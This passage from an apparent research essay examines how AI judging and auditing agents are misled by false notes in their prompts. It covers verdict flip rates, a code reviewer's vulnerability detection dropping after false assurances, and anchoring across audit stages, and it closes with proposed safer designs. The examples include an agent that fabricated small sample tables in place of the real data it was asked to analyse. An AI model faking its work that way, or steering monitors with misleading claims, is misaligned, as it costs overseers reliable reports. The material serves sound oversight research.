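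AuditBench offers some support for this. With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs overall, but it found the behaviour in the animal-welfare model in nearly every run and in the Contextual Optimism models in hardly any. If every behaviour were equally easy to find, ten independent runs would find a given one almost 99% of the time. As it is, ten more runs on the Contextual Optimism models would mostly fail again, while one run with the right tool would probably succeed.

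The rest of the argument is harder to test, because an error that nobody catches doesn't appear in anyone's data. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of research papers and another team, with help from agents, tries to find them. That would measure how well reviewers catch planted errors, though agents' accidental errors may be easier or harder to spot.

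## When a judging agent is told what to expect

Developers use judging agents to decide whether another agent has finished its task or whether some code is safe. An auditor has to come up with its own hypothesis, but a judging agent often receives one in its prompt, which may contain a reviewer's comment or the result of a cheaper automatic check. A judge with tools could test that hypothesis before accepting it.

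### One false sentence

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, had four models judge another agent's work. Each judge got the full record of that work and tools for inspecting the result, such as running code, querying a database, opening files or searching the web, depending on the task. The tasks came from five datasets covering databases, file organisation, web research, terminal work and software repair. Each dataset has its own deterministic check of whether the work succeeded, so the researchers knew the right verdict.

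Each model judged each piece of work three times without a hint, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then had the model judge the work three more times, with a sentence in its instructions that contradicted this verdict. If the model had passed the work, they told it that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently found some requirements unmet. If the model had failed the work, they told it that the expert had found every requirement met.

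The harmful flip rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong. The table pools the five datasets.

| Judge | Right without a note | Correct verdicts lost to a false note | Wrong verdicts corrected by a true note | Right if every note is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 38% | 65% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 28% | 42% | 51% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 24% | 46% | 55% |
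| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 11% | 33% | 67% |

If each dataset counts equally, Opus 4.7's harmful flip rate is 40%, the highest of the four. Opus was the most accurate judge without a note and the least accurate with a false one. Rates on single datasets vary much more. Qwen3 lost 36 of its 47 correct verdicts on the database tasks, while Sonnet lost 10 of 393 on software repair. Sonnet had also produced the repairs it was judging, which may have made it less likely to switch from approving them to rejecting them.

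Some of these verdicts would have changed even without a note, because a model doesn't always judge the same work the same way. Brown and colleagues don't report how often a second set of runs without a note disagreed with the first. This matters most for a weaker note, from someone who had only skimmed the work but suspected a problem. That note overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, and chance may account for part of that.

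Every judge changed its verdict to match a true note more often than to match a false one, so none of them followed the notes blindly. But the wrong verdicts that true notes corrected were probably on harder tasks, where the judge was less confident.

### Three ways to reach the wrong verdict

Brown and colleagues had three other model runs compare each harmful flip with the same judge's work without the note and sort the flips into three kinds.

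In the most common kind of error, the judge overrides its own correct conclusion. One agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge counted the records, checked their numbering and looked up individual customers. Without a note, it passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. When given a note that the work had failed, it found the same evidence and wrote that this strongly indicated success, but it still failed the work, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." The agents that noticed missing data but answered as before had also read the evidence correctly.

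A judge can also invent support for what it was told to expect. In one case, another agent had sorted nine files into folders by size, and the judge confirmed that all nine were in the right place. It then noticed the word "backup" in the folder's path and decided that the real check probably looked at a different copy. It had no evidence for this, and the folder it had inspected was the one being evaluated.

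In the third kind, the judge stops at the first evidence that agrees with the note. An agent that was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees made up tables with 12 rows and analysed those instead. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. With a note that the work was complete, the judge saw the real tables listed but never queried them. It noticed that the agent seemed to have created its own sample data, called this a minor concern and rated the work 95% complete.

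Overriding made up 67% of harmful flips for Sonnet and 75% for Opus, while the open-weight models' failures were spread more evenly over the three kinds. Three people also labelled 97 of the flips, and their majority labels were 73% overriding, 18% stopping early and 9% invented support. The models' labels matched the human majority on 74% of these flips, but the models labelled 26 as invented support and people labelled nine, so invented support is probably rarer than the models' labels suggest.

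"Overriding" also covers cases in which the judge changes how it interprets a borderline fact. In one web research task, the answer had to link to a Wikipedia page but only named the page in a footnote. The judge accepted the footnote as implying the link when it had no note, but counted it as a missing link when it had a note of failure. It interpreted an ambiguous fact in light of what it had been told, rather than setting aside its own conclusion. The people who rated the same child's test performance differently depending on her supposed background did the same.

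### Do longer investigations make it worse?

The two Claude judges flipped more often in runs where they took more turns (correlations of 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet). The open-weight judges flipped less often in longer runs (−0.27 for GPT-OSS and −0.12 for Qwen3). Brown and colleagues conclude that prompting the Claude judges to look harder wouldn't fix the problem.

The correlations don't adequately support that conclusion, because the judges decided how long to investigate, and difficult tasks take more turns and also leave more room for doubt. The calculation also pools datasets that differ in length and flip rate, which can produce a correlation even if investigating longer has no effect within any of them.

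The conflict with the note may also cause the long investigation. A judge that has been told of a failure and can't find one has a reason to keep looking. In the database example, the judge already had evidence pointing to success when it went back to recount the records and reconcile them with the expert's claim. The open-weight judges stopped early more often, so more of their failures would fall in short runs.

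Researchers could test whether longer investigation makes a judge easier to mislead by randomly assigning the same judge 5, 15 or 30 tool calls on the same tasks, with and without the false note. If the note misled the judge more at 30 calls than at 5, the longer investigation would be the cause.

### Which notes did the most damage

To compare wordings, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 records of failed work and a list of seven or nine kinds of error, and asked which were present. They then added a note naming all the kinds. The table shows the share of previously unmarked errors that Sonnet marked as present with the note.

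| What varied | Share newly marked |
|---|---|
| *Who had found the errors* | |
| A domain expert | 80% |
| A reviewer | 69% |
| Nobody named | 62% |
| An automated checker | 54% |
| An earlier AI judge | 38% |
| *How certain the finding was* | |
| "Definitely" | 62% |
| "Likely" | 41% |
| "Possibly" | 22% |
| *What the note did* | |
| Stated that the errors were present | 46–65% |
| Asked the judge to check for them | 22–24% |

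These errors had no answer key, so some of the extra marks may have been right. The strongest version of the note had a larger effect in the judge's instructions (77%) than as a line in the record of the other agent's work (43%).

False notes of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false notes of success on four of the five datasets. The rates were 53% and 14% on the web research tasks, and 61% and 34% on the database tasks. One likely reason is that a false note of failure is harder to refute, which is another case of Popper's asymmetry. One failed check is enough to show that the work is incomplete, but however many checks succeed, they can't rule out an unmet requirement, because the flaw may be somewhere the judge hasn't looked.

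Software repair was the exception, with rates of 21% for false notes of failure and 36% for false notes of success. Brown and colleagues suggest that the records there often contained passing tests, which are hard to dismiss. Such tests would make a false note of failure about good work less convincing and a false note of success about bad work more convincing.

### False claims about code

Models reviewing code seem to have the opposite weakness. *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on about 250 files with known vulnerabilities and on the repaired versions of those files. The five prompts ranged from a firm statement that the code was vulnerable to a firm statement that it wasn't. Telling the models that the code was free of bugs lowered their detection rates by between 16 and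 93 percentage points, but telling them that it was vulnerable hardly changed the number of false alarms.

However, the false alarms had little room to increase, because most models flagged at least 88% of the repaired files even with a neutral prompt, according to a later version of the paper. The later version also covers newer models. When these were told there were no vulnerabilities, a larger share of the ones they still reported were real. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share rose from 54% to 62%. The prompt apparently made the models demand more evidence before reporting a vulnerability. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) similarly found, across eight models, that context such as an earlier "safe" or "vulnerable" verdict changed how readily the models flagged code, but not how well they told safe code from vulnerable code.

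Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, made a cleaner comparison by using true and false notes about the same operations in the same code. With true notes, deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions. When the notes falsely assured it that the missing safety check was there, it recognised 64%. But when the notes falsely warned that a repaired function lacked a check, its accuracy rose from 67% to 79%, because it looked for the check and found it. Seven other models were also misled more by false assurances than by false alarms.

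The results are consistent with each other if a claim's effect depends on whether it leads the judge to a test that could refute it. The false alarms in Liu and Gao's study pointed to a particular operation, and inspecting it once was enough to refute them. The note that "some requirements" were unmet didn't identify anything specific to inspect. Inspection would also have refuted the false assurances, but a judge that accepts that a check is in place has little reason to look for it.

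### Confirmation bias or deference?

A judge with confirmation bias favours a belief it already holds, which is different from deferring to somebody else's verdict because that person is likely to be right. Brown and colleagues call the whole effect "confirmation bias", although they also describe the most common failure as deference. Mitropoulos and colleagues used "confirmation bias" in the first version of their paper and "framing effect" in the later one.

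The difference matters because deference can be reasonable. Without notes, the four judges were right about three-quarters of the time, or odds of 3 to 1. Suppose that experts are right 90% of the time, or 9 to 1, and that their errors are unrelated to the judge's. A judge with only this information should follow the expert whenever they disagree, and would be right in 75% of those cases. But if the judge has checked the database and is justifiably 99% sure that the work succeeded, the expert's contrary verdict should lower its confidence only to about 92%. It should still pass the work and report the disagreement.

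The evidence points to a mixture of deference and confirmation bias. The judge that wrote "I defer" was deferring, and notes from an expert had twice the effect of notes from an earlier AI judge. Unattributed notes still had most of the effect, but a model may treat anything in its instructions as coming from whoever is in charge. The judge that never queried the real employee tables was biased in choosing its tests, and the one that reread the footnote was biased in interpreting a result.

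Researchers could find out whether a note affected a judge's choice of tests, its interpretation of the results, or only its verdict by giving its evidence to two new judges that never see the note. One would get only the raw test outputs, and the other only the written findings, without the verdict. Suppose the first judge failed the work it was judging. If both new judges pass that work, the note changed only the first judge's final decision, which is deference. If only the judge with the written findings fails it, the note affected how the first judge interpreted its results. If both fail it, but a judge that ran its own tests without a note passes it, the first judge probably chose its tests badly.

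A second experiment would withdraw the note by telling the judge, after the investigation but before the verdict, that the researchers had chosen it by tossing a coin. A judge that was only deferring to the note should go back to its own evidence. A judge with confirmation bias might still reach the verdict the note suggested, like the participants who kept believing they were good at spotting real suicide notes after learning that their feedback had been decided in advance. The researchers could also let a judge form a wrong first impression by itself, from a misleading part of the record. If it was reluctant to give that impression up, deference couldn't be the reason.

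### What the remedies cost

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts lost to a false note | Wrong verdicts corrected by a true note |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| A warning that earlier verdicts may be unreliable | 5% | 12% |
| Advice drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| A checklist that requires evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
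| A second pass that overturns failing verdicts without evidence | 16% | 29% |

The warning worked best, but it also removed more than half of the corrections. On these figures, the warning improves accuracy only if the note is right in fewer than about 42% of the cases where the note and the judge disagree. If the notes come from a good human reviewer, the warning could easily lower accuracy.

Some of the lost corrections were luck, because the judge had adopted a note that happened to be true. But about a third came from better investigation. In one task, an agent had wrongly claimed that a film was on a director's list of favourites, and the website with the list was blocked. Without a note, the judge assumed that the claim was correct. A note saying that the agent had failed prompted a test that could refute the claim: the judge found an archived copy of the list and saw that the film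 wasn't there.

Instructions have also been unreliable in other studies. The instruction that worked best in Liu and Gao's first experiments failed on new code. Checking each of the tool's claims in a separate call and showing the model which ones had failed worked better. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by 12 percentage points when it was given false assurances, without reducing its accuracy when the notes were true. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been due to chance.

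### Audits in stages

In a large audit, one agent's summary often becomes the next agent's starting belief. For example, investigators given Petri's summaries tested its ideas instead of their own. Even a score without a summary can influence later judgments. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts described the text as a revision and included a randomly picked low score as its score from an earlier round. With these prompts, seven of the eight models gave lower ratings on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rating fell by 0.7 points, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the earlier score reduced the effect.

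Hiding the earlier conclusion from the final judge may not be enough. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a system for spotting illicit Bitcoin transactions, in which one agent gathers evidence and another judges it. The judge tended to follow a risk score from earlier in the process, even when the researchers had changed that score. Removing the score from the judge's prompt didn't solve the problem, because the first agent had seen it while gathering the evidence. Part of the problem was that the evidence could itself contain risk scores, but an agent that expects a crime may also collect different evidence from one that doesn't.

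A second judge that reads the first one's verdict therefore adds less protection than it seems to. Opus 4.7 reached the right verdict in 76% of cases without a note, but in only 47% when it read a false note first. If it reviewed an earlier stage's mistakes, and its own errors were unrelated to them, reading the earlier verdict would cut the share it caught from about three-quarters to less than half. Sonnet's responses suggest that a summary might do less damage if it named another AI as its source. Even then, agreement between the two stages wouldn't count as two independent findings.

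A safer arrangement is to give the second agent the original conversations and tool outputs, have it record a provisional verdict, and only then show it the first agent's conclusion. A person can look into the cases where the two agents disagree. The second agent should also run some of its own probes, because the first agent chose which evidence to collect based on its hypothesis.

If the second agent has to be given a conclusion first, the first agent should state it as a specific claim to check. For example, "The model criticised flawed work from all 20 users who said they were students" describes a test the second agent can repeat and shows which kinds of users haven't been tested, while "The model isn't sycophantic" does neither. Developers can test this arrangement in an auditing game by giving the second agent a false summary and counting how often it corrects the error.
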